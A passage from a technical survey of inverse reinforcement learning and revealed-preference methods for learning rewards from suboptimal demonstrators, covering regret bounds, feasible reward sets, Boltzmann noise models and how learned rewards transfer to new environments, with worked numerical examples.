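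Dewasurendra tested the method on film ratings from ten users. Each user faced 256 menus of ten films, and the demonstrated choice was the film the user had rated highest. A preference model fitted to the ratings served as the true reward. The learner's total loss averaged 3.5, compared with 14.8 for the demonstrated choices. The learner could beat the demonstrations because the reward class had only one unknown number per user, so inconsistent ratings could largely cancel out. The class was built to contain the fitted model, so the experiment does not test the method with a misspecified class.

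The method may recommend an action that is not the best under any single candidate reward function. A designer can therefore get good recommendations without a reward function. The method is also slow, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with d.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the bound on expected total loss to 2²¹·√d, where d is the number of attributes and the weights and actions have length at most 1. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 13·√d with a deterministic, polynomial-time algorithm. For 100 attributes, the total loss stays below 130 regardless of the number of rounds.

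The order √d is optimal. Suppose each of the first d menus offers a choice between +1 and −1 unit of a new attribute, and the true weights are 1/√d with random signs. Earlier rounds give no information about the next sign, so the learner loses 1/√d on average in each of these rounds, or √d in total.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm moves its estimate towards the difference between the demonstrator's action and its own, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored. Earlier algorithms of this type shortened their steps permanently, so each reduction had to be small. The new algorithm can make larger reductions because it cancels each one once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction. Its guarantee requires the demonstrator's action to be at least as good as the learner's recommendation in every round, a condition that earlier guarantees for suboptimal demonstrators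 did not need. The 70/30 demonstrator violates this condition whenever the learner recommends the better action and the demonstrator picks the other.

### Revealed preferences

Economists study the same problem with purchases as the demonstrations. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) considers a buyer who faces random prices and a random budget and buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility. The learner has to find a utility function that predicts future purchases. The paper gives efficient algorithms for linear utilities and some concave ones, and the number of purchases they need to observe is polynomial in the number of goods.

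Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, showed that for linear utilities over d goods, d/ε purchases are necessary and sufficient for a prediction error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. For ten goods and an error of 5%, this is about 200 purchases, ignoring constants. The rate is fast because the setting is realizable, meaning that a single linear utility explains every purchase.

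The guarantee concerns prediction error, so it also limits the value lost by buying on the customer's behalf, but it does not determine the utilities themselves. A customer who can take at most one unit of each good buys in decreasing order of utility per unit of price until the money runs out. Doubling every utility leaves this order unchanged, so the learner can infer at most the ratios between utilities from the purchases.

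The approach extends to buyers whose choices no linear utility function explains. The benchmark is then the utility function that mispredicts their choices least often, which can be as misleading as a best imitator that always picks the worst action.

### Several demonstrators with known limits

The results so far concern single choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks with many steps. The designer declares how far, at most, each demonstrator may fall short of the optimal policy. The learner then keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits, instead of choosing a single best-fitting reward. If the environment's dynamics are known, linear constraints describe this feasible set.

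In the 70/30 example, let the reward be u for x and 1 − u for y, with u between 0 and 1. Suppose x is better and the designer correctly declares a limit of 0.3. The feasible set then contains all u from 0.29 to 1. Adding a second demonstrator, who picks x 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1, raises the lower end to 0.44.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any feasible reward. In the example, this falls from 0.43 to 0.11 with the second demonstrator. They prove that the error is at most

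distance between the demonstrator's and the optimal policy's visit frequencies + declared limit,

where the distance adds up the differences over all state-action pairs. The bound also holds for any mixture of demonstrators. For the second demonstrator it is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Another theorem does not require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. A poor demonstrator can still rule out wrong rewards if the declared limit on their suboptimality is tight, because under some wrong rewards their suboptimality would exceed it. Adding a demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink the feasible set if their limit is below the share of time they spend in state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends half their time in other pairs, the limit must be below 0.005. This threshold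 is small partly because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to one over all pairs.

All of this assumes that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards the learner is looking for. The limits, rather than the demonstrations, determine which action looks better. If y is better, the 70/30 demonstrator falls 0.7 short of optimal, so a limit of 0.3 excludes the true reward. A cautious limit of 0.7 would allow either action to be better, but would also leave every u between 0 and 1 feasible.

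The theorems assume that the visit frequencies are known exactly, so they do not establish how many demonstrations the learner needs. With finite data, the limits have to allow for sampling error. For 10,000 choices from the single menu, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

The feasible set always contains the constant reward, under which every demonstrator is optimal. Therefore, even with zero error, optimizing an arbitrary feasible reward may not produce a good policy. Kim and colleagues add criteria for selecting a reward from the set. They also construct examples in which two common methods, one based on likelihood and one on rankings of the demonstrators, keep a constant error while the bound for the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small.

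### Demonstrators with a known noise model

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) replaces declared limits with a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. In this model, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The learner knows β and the dynamics, and starts with a prior distribution over rewards.

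The aim is to find a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has value within ε of the optimal policy's. This benchmark is higher than the demonstrator's value, but it is attainable. Under the model, the demonstrator takes better actions more often, which rules out the opposite reward in the 70/30 example.

Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed. A simple calculation for two actions shows how that number depends on β. If the better action is worth ε more and β·ε is small, the demonstrator picks it with a probability of about 1/2 + β·ε/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the more frequent action is then the better one with probability at least 1 − δ after about

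8·log(1/δ) / (β·ε)²

choices. For β·ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,400. A perfectly rational demonstrator would need to choose only once in each state.

The learner can need fewer demonstrations if it chooses where they start. An earlier method picked starting states where it expected the demonstrator's actions to be hardest to predict. It could keep picking states where several actions were equally good, because the demonstrator's choices there stay random no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose starting states that are expected to reveal the most about whether the learner's current policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Once the learner knows which action is better in a state, knowing the rewards there more precisely may not improve the policy.

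The guarantee is a probability under the learner's own posterior, so it depends on the prior and the noise model. In the earlier three-action example, the demonstrator chose the bad action most often. Under a Boltzmann model, the learner infers that this action is the best, and more data increase its confidence in the mistake.

### Why a good fit may not carry over

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) emphasize in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy leaves many rewards possible. These rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment.

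Suppose a delivery robot's reward is its speed plus w times the damage it causes, and it observes a demonstrator in a building where nothing can break. In that building, every w has the same suboptimality loss, prediction error and log loss, and leads to the same actions. In a new building, the robot can take a corridor with a speed of 1 or a shortcut past glass shelves with a speed of 1.2 and damage of 1. The shortcut is better if w is above −0.2 and worse if w is below that.

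Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways of choosing a policy in this situation. Some methods use any reward that fits, some minimize the largest possible loss, and others minimize the average loss under a prior. The robot's choice depends on which of these rules it follows and on the range of w the designer allows.

| Rule | w from −1 to 1 | w from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward that fits | either route | either route |
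| Smallest worst-case loss | shortcut in 60% of trips | shortcut in 20% of trips |
| Smallest average loss, all w equally likely | shortcut | corridor |

Knowing that damage is never good changes the answer more than any number of demonstrations from the first building could. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over a symmetric range of values is not neutral, because it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. They propose priors that correct this bias and make the choice less arbitrary, but these priors contain no information about glass.

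A reward can also fail to transfer because its scale is wrong. If the learner assumes β = 1, the 70/30 demonstrator appears to value x at 0.85 more than y. If β is really 2, the difference is only 0.42. Both values lead to the same choice on the original menu. But if the new environment reduces the reward for x by 0.6, the learner still picks x and gets 0.18 less each time than it would from y.

The regret bounds for online inverse optimization cover new menus, even ones that an adversary chooses, because the learner keeps receiving demonstrations. The robot may take the shortcut on its first trip, but it then sees an optimal demonstrator choose the corridor and can correct w. A reward learned from a fixed set of demonstrations and deployed elsewhere gets no such correction.
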